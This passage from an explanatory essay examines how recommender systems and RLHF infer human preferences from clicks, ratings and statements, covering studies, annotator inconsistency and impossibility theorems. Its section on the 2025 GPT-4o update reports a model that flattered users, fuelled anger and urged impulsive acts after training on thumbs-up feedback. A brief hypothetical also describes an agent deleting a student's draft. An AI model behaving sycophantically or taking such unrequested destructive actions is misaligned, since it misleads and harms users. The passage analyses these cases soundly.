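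Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, went further and delivered recommendations of both kinds. They first asked 898 people how much they would "actually" and "ideally" want to read each of 52 posts of news articles. They used the answers to train models that predict both ratings from a person's reactions to other posts. They then recommended one article to each of 6,488 new participants, chosen by the "actual" model, by the "ideal" model or at random. The main comparison, shown in the table, covers 2,504 people for whom the two models picked different articles. Except for the decision to read, the figures are average answers on a seven-point scale.

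| Outcome | Article from the "actual" model | Article from the "ideal" model |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Found it enjoyable | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

People also said they would pay about a fifth more for the service that matched their ideals. On these figures, a company that judged its recommendations by clicks would pick the version users valued less.

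Both models learned from statements, though, so the study compares two kinds of self-report, one of which predicts clicks better. The outcomes also share a weakness with the "ideal" question. The "ideal" model tended to recommend personal-finance tips and the "actual" model a paternity scandal, and most people know that the finance tips sound more respectable. Someone who gives the respectable answer about what they would ideally read may well give it again when asked whether the article made them better off, and the two answers will then agree even if the article did no good. None of the outcomes recorded what readers did later, such as whether they saved any money. However, participants admitted that they enjoyed the "ideal" model's articles less, so they were not just praising whatever sounded respectable.

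Serving stated preferences need not reduce engagement. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a system now in use for Facebook's short videos. Each day Facebook asks a random sample of viewers how well the video they have just seen matches their interests. Viewers agreed with only 48.3 per cent of the matches identified by Meta's earlier rules of thumb, but with 63.2 per cent of those identified by a model trained on the survey answers. The model predicts the answers from behaviour, so it can also score videos for people who never saw the survey. In a test on more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4 per cent and total engagement by 5.2 per cent. But the question sets a low bar, because a video can match viewers' interests even when they would rather not be watching it, as with the party guest and the potato chips.

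One of China's largest short-video platforms ran a campaign encouraging users to go to bed, but it increased late-night viewing. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) analysed the campaign, which ran for about a week in spring 2022, in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short clips telling viewers it was late and time to sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform boosted these clips in the feeds of a random tenth of its users, and stopped boosting them for each user once a clip had appeared. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. During the campaign week, late-night use rose by 14.75 per cent and overall use by 2.18 per cent, and the increase lasted for weeks after the boosts ended.

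Luo and colleagues think the recommender had been showing some users too few celebrity videos. When those users responded to the reminders, it inferred that they liked celebrities and showed them more celebrity entertainment. The researchers describe this as the system correcting a mistaken estimate of users' true preferences, but that description takes the viewing at face value. Someone who watches a favourite actor say "go to bed" may want more of the actor or may want to go to bed, and the recommender could act on only the first. The researchers measured use, so they can't tell whether people were glad to have spent the extra time.

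Moving away from engagement ranking doesn't automatically make people better off either. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to test five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 American election. The 9,386 volunteers included a control group that kept the platforms' own rankings. The alternatives favoured posts that were constructive, informative or likely to appeal across party lines, and they slightly reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties. People spent a little less time on Facebook and Reddit and a little more on X, reported slightly worse experiences, and showed no change in well-being. Northwestern University (2026) reports a better result from an eight-week experiment with 2,000 users of Bluesky, a smaller network. A chronological feed and a feed designed to diversify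 what people saw both kept the experience positive while showing less contentious material than an engagement-based feed.

Researchers designed the alternative rankings in both experiments with social goals in mind, so neither experiment tested a feed built on what each user would want on reflection. But Stray and colleagues' result counts against the idea that engagement ranking must be making people miserable and that almost any replacement would be better.

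### Asking people instead

On MovieLens, asking members to predict their own ratings worked well with the few who answered. They made 26,020 forecasts, and in 551 cases the member rated the film at least a day later. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.69 between those 551 forecasts and the later ratings. The correlation was 0.34 for the site's own predictions, and between 0.54 and 0.59 for recommenders that the researchers trained on up to 33 million ratings. A member may know that the trailer didn't interest them, or that a friend with good taste loved the film, and a database of ratings doesn't include that information.

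MovieLens asked members about one particular film, while Ellis and Huang asked for a general policy that an agent could apply to new cases, which is much harder to write. This difference may explain why the two results look like opposites. Members' earlier forecasts about other films were no substitute for a forecast about the film in question, which suggests that their knowledge was quite specific.

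The experiments also tested predictions against different outcomes. Ellis and Huang found that choices predicted later choices better than statements did, while Chen and colleagues found that statements were better at predicting later ratings, which are themselves statements. Because of this difference, neither result can settle which kind of evidence is closer to what people really want, though both may be correct.

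The MovieLens result has limits. People tend to watch films they expect to like, so the 551 cases are not a random sample, though the members' advantage remained when the researchers reweighted the data to account for this. For old films with many ratings, the recommenders did as well as the members or better. Chen and colleagues also cite psychological research in which people predicted their enjoyment of an event more accurately from a stranger's reaction than from a description of the event.

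The usefulness of people's stated preferences depends on how they are asked. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) tested feeds based on what people said they wanted. When the feed was based on an interview, 48 per cent preferred it to a baseline feed and 29 per cent preferred the baseline. When it was based on a structured form, 33 per cent preferred it, 28 per cent preferred the baseline, and the rest were indifferent. An agent that relied on the form would have concluded that asking people what they wanted did little to improve their feeds.

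Statements are also behaviour, so an observer needs an observation model for them, just as it does for purchases. The smoker may express the wish to quit more firmly to a doctor than to a friend outside a pub, perhaps partly from wishful thinking and partly from a desire to look sensible. An agent that has only the doctor's notes has evidence from just one setting, much like a streaming service that has only evening data.

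### What a thumbs-up records

People's ratings of chatbots are also statements, but quick ones. In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days because the updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what the company thinks went wrong. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. It also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Before the release, a small number of users tried the new model and seemed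 to like it, while some of the company's expert testers thought it felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, so it followed the users' reaction and released the update.

User ratings probably contributed to the damage. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* cites Sharma and colleagues, who found in existing preference data that people are more likely to prefer answers that match a user's views. But OpenAI calls its assessment an early one and reports no comparison in which only the thumbs signal was missing. The case is therefore good evidence that a bad model can receive favourable ratings, but weaker evidence of how much of the damage those ratings caused.

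A thumbs-up is an explicit judgement of an answer the user has read, so it would also be too simple to say that OpenAI had mistaken behaviour for preference. But users give that judgement on the spot. Someone whom the model had encouraged to send a furious email might rate the advice highly at the time and very differently a week later. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused "too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

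OpenAI reversed the update after two days of monitoring early use and internal signals, including further feedback from users. It also had a written standard, its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave and discourages sycophancy. So when one measure of what users liked proved misleading, OpenAI relied partly on its own standard. Users may well share that standard on reflection, but the company's account contains no evidence of whether they do.

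### When there may be no preference to find

A thumbs-up, a click or a survey answer can misreport what someone prefers. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that people often have no preference to misreport. People answer questions on which they have no opinion, and make up judgements on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

The researchers looked for signs of this in PRISM, a dataset in which people score chatbot answers out of 100. In one exchange, a user says hello and the chatbot offers to help. One annotator saw this exchange three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100. It's hard to believe that this person had a true score for a greeting, but a noisily rational model would treat the three scores as noisy readings of one.

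Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which an annotator's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points, and sorted them by probable cause. In 25 cases, they judged that the content gave no basis for a preference. In 14, they thought the annotator had formed a judgement on the spot. For example, one annotator scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 on one occasion and 54 on another, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. They attributed four cases to measurement faults, such as careless reading, and one to a real but unsettled opinion.

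These proportions don't apply to ratings in general. The researchers picked the 44 cases because they were inconsistent, and sorted them by their own reading of the content. In the wider set of 683 near-identical pairs from PRISM, annotators' two scores were within 15 points of each other about 80% of the time.

A second dataset, PluriHarms, shows why the inconsistent minority could matter. Its annotators rated how harmful requests to a chatbot were. One gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. Less consistent annotators also tended to be more lenient, so their ratings did not just vary randomly around everyone else's. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6 per cent of requests.

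According to the paper's summary, this filtering also shifted mean ratings by more than 13 points. But in the analysis, 13.19 points is the gap in mean ratings between the more and less consistent halves of the annotators. If both halves supplied the same number of ratings, dropping one would move the overall mean by half that gap, about 6.6 points.

The results don't establish that the consistent annotators had the true preferences or that ordinary training data are too lenient about harm. An annotator who gives almost everything a score above 90 has little room to be inconsistent, so strictness could produce consistency without better judgement. Consistent choices can also be biased. A viewer with a strong present bias plays another episode night after night, and a filter for consistency would keep every one of those choices. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would lead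 to better reward models.

They do make a good case that some inconsistency needs something other than a correction for bias. In the greeting example, even a perfect theory of the annotator's biases would probably recover nothing, because the annotator had no view about the greeting. The annotator who scored the role-model answer may have liked balance and disliked evasion without ever weighing one against the other. A designer who wants a single score for that answer has to weigh them.

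## Building known biases into the observation model

A designer who suspects that people have a particular bias can write it into the observation model and use Bayes' rule to estimate how strongly it affects each person. Evans and colleagues did this for false beliefs and for temptation, and later researchers reused the kinds of biased planner that Evans's group had simulated.

### Doughnuts and the vegetarian café

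Evans and colleagues' program estimates a person's values and biases together. It uses hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of a future outcome by 1 + (rate × delay). With a rate of 1 per day, $110 tomorrow counts as $55, so the person takes $100 today instead. But $100 in 30 days counts as about $3.23 and $110 in 31 days as about $3.44, so the person prefers to wait for the larger sum, then switches to the $100 when day 30 arrives.

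A naive planner assumes that their future self will weigh things as they do now, while a sophisticated planner predicts that their weighting will change and plans around it.

Evans and colleagues illustrate the difference with a walk to lunch. A town has a vegetarian café and two identical doughnut shops, and the shortest way to the café passes the door of the further doughnut shop. Using invented numbers, suppose doughnuts are worth 10, the café meal is worth 18, and the discount rate is 1 per step. The nearer doughnut shop is five steps away and the further one six. The café is eight steps away by the short route and nine by a detour that avoids the doughnuts.

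At the start, the café is worth 18/9 = 2 by the short route and 1.8 by the detour, while the doughnut shops are worth 1.67 and 1.43. Alice, who is naive, takes the short route. At the door of the doughnut shop, the doughnuts are worth 10 and the café, now two steps further on, is worth only 6, so she goes in. Beth, who is sophisticated, knows at the start that the short route would end in doughnuts worth 1.43 to her, so she takes the detour.

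Alice's walk would be odd if she simply wanted doughnuts, because the other shop was closer, or if she wanted the café and never felt tempted. With these distances, she behaves as she does only if the café meal is worth between 15 and 30. If it were worth less, she would go straight to the nearer doughnut shop, and if it were worth more, she would walk past the further one. So if Alice is naive, her walk shows that she prefers the café, even though she ate doughnuts.

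That conclusion depends on ruling out other explanations. Alice may be erratic, or may not know that the nearer shop is open. Beth's route also passes a noodle shop, and if it was closed that day, she may have wanted noodles and settled for the café. Evans and colleagues' program weighs such explanations against temptation.

The researchers then gave the program three episodes in which the same person bought doughnuts twice and took Beth's detour to the café once. The program assigned a probability of 0.59 to the person preferring the café, even though the person bought doughnuts more often. That is not a firm conclusion, but the probability rose when the researchers gave high noise a lower prior probability. A version that didn't allow for changes of mind inferred a preference for doughnuts and had to treat the detour as a random error.

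### What human judges made of it

There is no way to check what Alice really wants, so Evans and colleagues compared their program with people. In one experiment, 120 participants saw either Alice's walk or Beth's. They knew that the walker had accurate information and had already seen two episodes suggesting that she preferred the café. Participants gave their highest ratings to explanations in which Alice gave in to temptation or Beth avoided it. They gave lower ratings to explanations based on a wish for variety or a simple liking for doughnuts or long walks.

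Without that background, temptation was a less popular explanation. When another 71 people wrote their own accounts of one of the walks, they mentioned false beliefs and ordinary preferences, such as liking the second doughnut shop better, more often than temptation. The program also ranked temptation below these because, as the numbers above show, temptation explains the walk only if the café's value falls within a limited range. A person who doesn't know about the nearer shop might value the café at almost anything below the doughnuts. Evans and colleagues report that people and the program agreed on the three most likely of four kinds of explanation, a modest achievement because it amounts to agreeing on which was least likely.

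The comparison for the three episodes is weaker still. The paper compares the 54 per cent of judges who thought the person preferred the café with the program's 59 per cent. But that is 27 judges out of 50, a result that chance could easily produce if people were evenly divided. The two figures also measure different things, because the first is the share of judges who chose the café and the second is how confident the program was in that answer. If every judge had been 59 per cent sure of the café, all 50 would have picked it. Some judges may also have thought of doughnuts as a temptation before they saw where the person walked, which the program could not do.

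The experiments give fair evidence that people explain behaviour by temptation when they have some reason to, and that a program can reproduce those explanations. They can't show that either the people or the program is right about the walker. Evans and colleagues acknowledge this and list finding a better standard than human judgement as a priority for later work.

### When the bias is known exactly

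An observer might know exactly how a person discounts the future and still not know what the person would choose without the bias. In Skalse and Abate's gym membership example, buying the membership has a value of −1, exercising −16 and the benefit that follows 30, and each step of delay discounts these values as it does for Alice. Before the purchase, the plan to join and exercise is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so a naive planner joins. At the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so the planner goes home.

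Now take somebody who enjoys owning a gym membership and dislikes exercise.

| | Buying the membership | Exercising | Benefit afterwards | Exercising, without discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to be fit | −1 | −16 | 30 | better than going home by 14 |
| Likes having the membership | 1 | −1 | 0 | worse than going home by 1 |

The second person also gains 1 by joining and would lose 1 by exercising. The two people join and go home with the same probabilities at every level of noise. An agent trying to serve their undiscounted preferences should encourage one of them to exercise and leave the other alone, but it cannot learn which is which, however many of their visits to this gym it observes.

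Skalse and Abate prove that the problem is general for naive and sophisticated planners, and for resolute ones, who stick to their original plan whatever they later feel. In nearly every environment where episodes must end, whatever the person's true rewards, some other set of rewards produces the same behaviour but would call for a different course of action without the discounting. The theorem concerns only one environment at a time, however. Watching these two people at a second gym with immediate benefits would tell them apart, because only the first would exercise there. Knowing a bias therefore helps most when the observer also sees the person choose under different delays.

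### Learning the bias from data

Designers seldom know the bias this well, and a wrong guess can do harm. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* gives an example. A graduate student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. The student has underestimated the work, a common error called the planning fallacy. An observer that accounts only for hyperbolic discounting may conclude that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and an agent acting on that conclusion might delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

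Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to avoid guessing people's biases by training a neural network to imitate the planner, the process that turns a person's preferences into behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann had proved that behaviour alone can't determine both the planner and the preferences, so the researchers had to add an assumption. In one version, they gave the network the simulated people's goals in 7,000 of 8,000 tasks and had it infer the goals in the rest. In the other, they gave it no goals but started from a network already trained to plan rationally, assuming that people are close to rational.

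The tasks were walks across a 14-by-14 grid with a few good and bad squares. Each method's score was the percentage of the greatest possible reward that someone would collect by planning perfectly for the goals it inferred. The version with known goals averaged 90 per cent, and the version that started by assuming rationality averaged 86 per cent. The second result depended almost entirely on that assumption, since the score fell to 3 per cent without it.

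Shah and colleagues were nonetheless disappointed. For perfectly rational simulated people, an exact planning algorithm scored 98 per cent and the networks about 87, and the researchers concluded that the networks' imprecision outweighed the benefit of learning the biases. Their full results complicate this conclusion. The table averages the scores for the five kinds of biased planner they simulated, first without random errors and then with them.

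| Method | Biased, no random errors | Biased, with random errors |
|---|---|---|
| Exact algorithm that assumes a rational planner | 95% | 56% |
| Network that assumes a noisily rational planner | 75% | 84% |
| Network that learned the planner from known goals | 87% | 93% |

The exact algorithm assumed the wrong model of all five planners, yet it still did best when they made no random errors. Shah and colleagues offer a likely reason for results of this kind. A biased walker usually reaches the best square eventually, and an observer who knows that square knows almost everything the task requires. This makes the grid a lenient test of whether biases matter. When the walkers also made random errors, the algorithm did far worse, presumably because it had to treat every error as deliberate. Real people make such errors, so the case for learning the planner looks better here than the paper's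 summary suggests.

Telling the network some of the goals gives it information that behaviour alone lacks. An observer can also get such information by intervening. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that deliberately making a person's choices fail can expose confirmation bias, whereas passive watching can't distinguish some simpler biases from the effects of a different environment.

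### How accurate the model has to be

*Human irrationality* (2021) examined how useful a correct model of a bias would be to a designer. It simulated people by changing one part of the standard equation for planning ahead at a time. For instance, changing the discounting produces short-sightedness, and changing the probabilities of good outcomes produces optimism. The paper relied on simulation because nobody has an independent record of a real person's preferences.

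When the observer wrongly took these people to be noisily rational, it could do worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its prior. In one such case from the paper, a short-sighted walker takes a small nearby reward because the larger one lies beyond their planning horizon. An observer that assumes noisy rationality infers from this choice that the small reward must be nearly as good as the large one.

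A rough model of the bias often removed much of the error caused by ignoring it. In many cases, modeling the right kind of bias was enough, even if its strength was wrong. An observer that mistook one form of short-sightedness for another still did better than one that assumed noisy rationality.

Biased behaviour can reveal more about preferences than rational behaviour does, if the observer models the bias correctly. In a driving simulation, the observer had to work out which of four sets of priorities a driver had. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged into the same gap whatever their priorities, so the observer learned almost nothing and typically gave the true set a probability of 25 per cent, the same as chance. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and the observer's probability for the true set rose to about 50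 per cent. A designer who discards biased choices may therefore lose evidence about what people want.

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) looked at small errors instead of large ones, and its theorems point both ways. When actions vary continuously, it is always possible to invent a person who behaves almost exactly as the designer assumes but whose true reward is very far from the inferred one. The trick is to alter the person's behaviour at precisely the actions that happen to be in the data. The paper considers this too contrived to worry about much. Its more hopeful bound, which needs an extra condition, is:

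average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × error in the model of the person

The model error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two sets of choice probabilities. The condition is that the logarithm of each choice's probability forms a single hill as the reward varies, with a curvature of at least c. If c is tiny, the bound allows large errors. The paper also gives a simple navigation problem in which the condition fails.

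It tested the idea on ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing pad. Players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers blended more of this behaviour into the assumed model, the inferred position of the pad became more accurate. In this experiment, the researchers knew what the players wanted because the game set their goal.

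A designer can't use the bound to check a model, however, because the bound compares the model with the person at the person's true reward, which the designer doesn't know. If the viewer choosing between sleep and another episode makes their mistake in the morning, the true values are 4 for pleasure and 3 for tiredness. With those values, a model of present bias predicts that the viewer will pick the episode 92 per cent of the time in the evening and 62 per cent in the morning. The real figures are 73 and 27, so the model is badly wrong by the theorem's measure. But the designer never sees this failure, because the fitting procedure can set tiredness to 6, which makes the model match both figures exactly.

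Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object to the bound on other grounds. They call its curvature condition opaque, and point out that the theorem requires a single best-fitting reward, which real data rarely identify. They also think it measures the distance between rewards in the wrong way. By that measure, multiplying every reward by a hundred is a large change, although the person's preferences stay the same. Reversing the sign of every reward is a small change if the rewards are all close to zero, although it reverses every preference. Using a distance based on how rewards rank courses of action, they conclude that very mild errors in the model of the person can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

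The two papers conflict less than they appear to. Skalse and Abate require a guarantee that holds for every reward function the observer considers possible, so a single bad case breaks it. The optimistic bound applies to an average over data sets, and the simulations cover typical cases. A designer who has good reason to suspect a particular bias will therefore probably do better by modelling it roughly than by assuming noisy rationality, though this isn't guaranteed. Most of the supporting evidence comes from small artificial worlds and may not carry over to shops and streaming services.

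### One precision for each annotation

The people who compare chatbot answers for RLHF may show dozens of biases, and a developer can't write a planner for each of them. Asking for comparisons instead of ratings doesn't solve the problem either, since Ji and colleagues found that comparisons have no provable advantage when they are as biased as ratings. Horter and colleagues tried something simpler in May 2026. They asked a language model how likely it was that each annotation reflected a cognitive bias, and lowered β for the suspicious ones:

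β = logistic(k(θ − D)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

D is the judge's estimate, between 0 and 1, that the annotation is biased. The threshold θ is the value of D at which β falls to one half, and k sets how steeply β falls. In the larger of the two experiments, θ was 0.4 and k was 30. An annotation with D = 0.3 then gets a β of 0.95 and one with D = 0.5 gets 0.05, so in practice this is close to either keeping an annotation or discarding it.

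A lower β for everybody can't reverse a majority, so it may seem odd that different values of β can. Take a question on which three annotators prefer a biased answer and one prefers a sound answer. Training adjusts the two scores until the labels are as probable as possible. Starting from equal scores, each label pushes in its own direction in proportion to its β. The sound answer therefore ends up with the higher score exactly when

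β of the sound label > 3 × β of each biased label

With the values just given, 0.95 against 0.05, the sound label wins easily.

This also explains why one variant failed. Horter and colleagues had the judge rate only how likely the question was to provoke a bias, without considering which answer the annotator chose. Every label on a question then got about the same β, and on their smaller test the language model did no better than with a fixed β. The judge has to consider the annotator's choice so that an annotator who avoids the bias keeps full weight.

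For the main experiment, the researchers adapted about 29,000 test questions covering 29 biases. Each question had one sound answer and one biased answer. Before any training on the simulated labels, their 7-billion-parameter language model gave the sound answer 42.4 per cent of the time.

| Biased labels to sound labels | Sound answers, β fixed at 1 | Sound answers, β set by the judge |
|---|---|---|
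| 1 to 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 to 1 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 to 1 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

So a model trained mostly on biased labels became less biased. A second language model also improved, from 45.8 to 60.0 per cent, and the first model's score on a general test of truthfulness hardly changed.

The 67.6 per cent is an average of very different results. For the 21 biases where the judge told biased answers from sound ones more than 85 per cent of the time, using its β values instead of a fixed β added over 80 percentage points. For the four where it was right less than 55 per cent of the time, which is close to chance, they added at most one point. Horter and colleagues describe the method as fairly insensitive to a noisy judge, but they tested this by adding noise and recalculating the β values, without retraining the language model. The results for individual biases are better evidence, and they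 suggest that the method works about as well as its judge.

The judge had some help as well. For each bias, the researchers used 20 labelled examples to check whether it was systematically picking the wrong answer as the biased one, and reversed its scores where it was. They could do so because their questions had an answer key. One well-known question of this type describes Linda, a former philosophy student who cared about social justice, and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most people choose the second, which can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Nobody has a similar proof that Alice should prefer the café. For matters of taste, a judge that marks the doughnuts as biased is answering the very question that the agent was supposed to investigate. (Horter and colleagues acknowledge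 a risk of paternalism here, and reply that they correct people only where psychologists have long documented errors.)

Another limitation is that the labels were simulated. Real annotators may have biases that the judge shares, because it learned from text that similar people wrote, and it would not detect those biases. The experiment also guaranteed that at least one label in six was sound, so there were always sound labels to learn from after the biased ones were downweighted.

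That matters because lowering β gives a suspect choice less weight without showing what the person would have chosen instead. β never goes below zero in this formula, so a choice can count for nothing but can't count as evidence for the alternative. Evans and colleagues' program includes a theory of how Alice's temptation works, so it can treat her route to the doughnuts as evidence that she prefers the café, but the theory has to be right for that inference to hold.

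A shopping agent that applied Horter and colleagues' method to the smoker's two years of receipts would set aside nearly every week and learn from the few in which the smoker bought no cigarettes. If the shop had run out of cigarettes in those weeks, the agent would learn nothing about whether the smoker wants to quit.

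## Why behaviour alone cannot separate bias from preference

Suppose the shopping agent had not only the smoker's receipts but also knew what the smoker would do in every possible situation, including an empty shop, a doubled price and a month without nicotine. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that even this knowledge would not be enough to determine what the smoker wants.

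Researchers already knew of milder versions of the problem. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare how economists and computer scientists infer preferences from choices over time. Both assume that people choose rationally, and both find that the same behaviour fits many reward functions, which give each action in each situation a number for how much the person wants it. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), even unlimited data on a nearly rational person leave some of this ambiguity. For example, a commuter who always takes the 8.10 train may enjoy the train or may just want to be at the office. An observer can find out which by waiting for the timetable to change, but a change of circumstances may not resolve the ambiguity that bias creates.

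### A planner for every preference

Armstrong and Mindermann divide a person into a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's good sense and all their biases. If π stands for the action the person takes in each situation, then

p(R) = π

The observer knows a person's behaviour π and wants to find their reward function R, but doesn't know the planner p that turns R into π. The basic theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. The proof is that a planner can ignore the reward function and output π whatever the person wants. Behaviour alone therefore can't rule out any reward function.

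Suppose a smoker faces only two situations. In the shop, the smoker buys cigarettes instead of gum. At the doctor's, the smoker talks about quitting instead of staying silent. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three "degenerate" explanations that fit any behaviour, including this.

| Planner | Reward function | What the smoker wants | What a helpful agent would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: acts the same whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Nothing | Anything at all |
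| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each thing the smoker does, 0 for the alternatives | To do exactly what they do | Keep the smoker buying cigarettes and talking about quitting |
| Perverse: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each thing the smoker does, 0 for the alternatives | To do anything else | Prevent both |

These explanations predict the smoker's behaviour perfectly, and so does the ordinary explanation that the smoker wants to quit but gives in to cravings. On the greedy explanation, the smoker just likes telling doctors "I want to quit".

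Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Everitt and colleagues to work out how badly an agent could do if it can't rule out any reward function. The agent's regret is the value it loses by not following the best course of action for the person's true reward function. Whatever the agent does, some reward function makes its regret at least half of the largest regret possible:

max over R of regret(agent's policy, R) ≥ ½ × largest possible regret

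In a single decision about whether to buy the cigarettes, with rewards between −1 and 1, the largest possible regret is 2, when the agent picks an option worth −1 over one worth 1. Always buying and never buying both risk a regret of 2. The safest policy is to toss a coin, which has an average regret of 1 in the worst case, half the maximum.

This bound is for the worst case, so an agent with good reason to think one reward function much more probable than the others could do better than a coin toss. Armstrong and Mindermann admit that the result is unsurprising when the observer assumes nothing about the planner. Their more interesting claim is that preferring simpler explanations, the usual remedy in science, doesn't help.

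### Why simplicity is not enough

They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a thing. One might hope that "wants to quit, but has a present bias" would need a shorter program than the silly explanations.

An explanation of a person's behaviour pairs a planner with a reward function. Any program that produces such a pair can also produce the behaviour, given a short extra instruction to apply the planner to the reward function. No explanation can therefore be much simpler than the shortest program for the behaviour. Adding a short instruction to that program, such as "ignore the reward" or "reward whatever this program does", gives a degenerate explanation that is about as simple as any explanation can be.

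The perverse explanation is one example of a general trick. We can reverse the sign of every reward in any explanation and change the planner so that it treats each reward function as its opposite. The two changes cancel out, so the behaviour stays the same. Every account in which the smoker prefers quitting to smoking therefore has an almost equally simple counterpart in which all the smoker's preferences are reversed.

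Other measures of simplicity don't fix this. Counting a program's running time as well as its length still leaves degenerate explanations among the simplest. Requiring only the reward function to be simple favours the indifferent planner, whose reward function is zero everywhere. Requiring only the planner to be simple favours the greedy one. Requiring both to be equally complex doesn't help either, because the degenerate explanations can be combined, for example by treating a smoker as indifferent on weekdays and greedy at weekends.

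Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that any reasonable explanation is more complex than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. For example, anchoring, the influence of an irrelevant number on a later judgement, seems to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They add that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple method of separating preferences from errors without finding one.

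These are good reasons to think that a reasonable explanation is complex, but human behaviour is complex too. The shortest program that produces the smoker's behaviour might work by calculating cravings and plans. The degenerate explanations would then have to contain that program and would be slightly longer, so simplicity would narrowly favour the right explanation.

A narrow advantage in program length can matter because, under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, so ten extra bits make it about a thousand times less probable. But the length of a program depends on the programming language, and a language in which finding the smallest value takes less code than finding the largest could reverse the advantage. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their result fails in some contrived languages. An observer who relies on a difference of a few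 bits is relying on a choice of language, so simplicity is still a poor basis for deciding what the smoker wants.

### What a normative assumption is

Armstrong and Mindermann connect their theorem to David Hume's argument that no conclusion about what ought to be follows purely from facts about what is. In their version, behaviour is the "is" and the reward function is the "ought". The comparison isn't exact, because whether the smoker craves nicotine is an ordinary fact. But judging the purchase a mistake requires a standard that a list of purchases doesn't contain.

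The gap also shows up in Bayes' rule. To calculate how probable some behaviour is given a reward function, an observer has to average over planners:

P(behaviour | R) = Σ P(behaviour | R, p) × P(p)

The sum runs over every planner p, so it requires P(p), the probability that people plan in the way p describes. An observer who hasn't assigned these probabilities has no observation model and can't start inferring preferences from behaviour.

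To separate bias from preference, an agent needs a normative assumption as well as data on behaviour. *Normative assumptions*, an online essay about the theorem, defines this as an assumption that distinguishes between two combinations of planner and reward function that produce the same behaviour. One example is that people are at least weakly rational. Another is that people are making an error, not expressing a taste, when they pay more for something because of the last digits of their social security number. The noisily rational model also contains a normative assumption, because it assumes that all errors are random.

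The essay also holds that these normative assumptions partly define what a person wants, rather than just helping an observer discover it. Someone who thinks preferences are brain states would disagree. On that view, the assumptions are hypotheses that may be true or false, but behaviour can't test them.

A poker game that Armstrong and Mindermann describe gives this view some support. Alice has a very strong hand, and only one unlikely pair of cards would let Bob beat her, but he has been playing very confidently. She calls. She may want the money, in which case she estimates her chances of winning from the cards and calls if they are above half. Or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win, in which case she estimates her chances from his manner and calls if they are below half. The call fits both motives, but Alice would be running a different algorithm in each case.

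Someone who could read Alice's algorithm could tell what she wanted, provided they knew which part of it represented the chance of winning. Brain data would need interpreting too, because the parts of a human brain aren't labelled. In practice, people would watch how Alice behaved when she knew Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that drawing conclusions from this behaviour already involves many normative assumptions.

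### Can ordinary evidence fill the gap?

People often agree about when someone has made a mistake. Almost nobody thinks that anchoring expresses a deep human value, for example. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from watching behaviour, because the theorem applies to human observers too.

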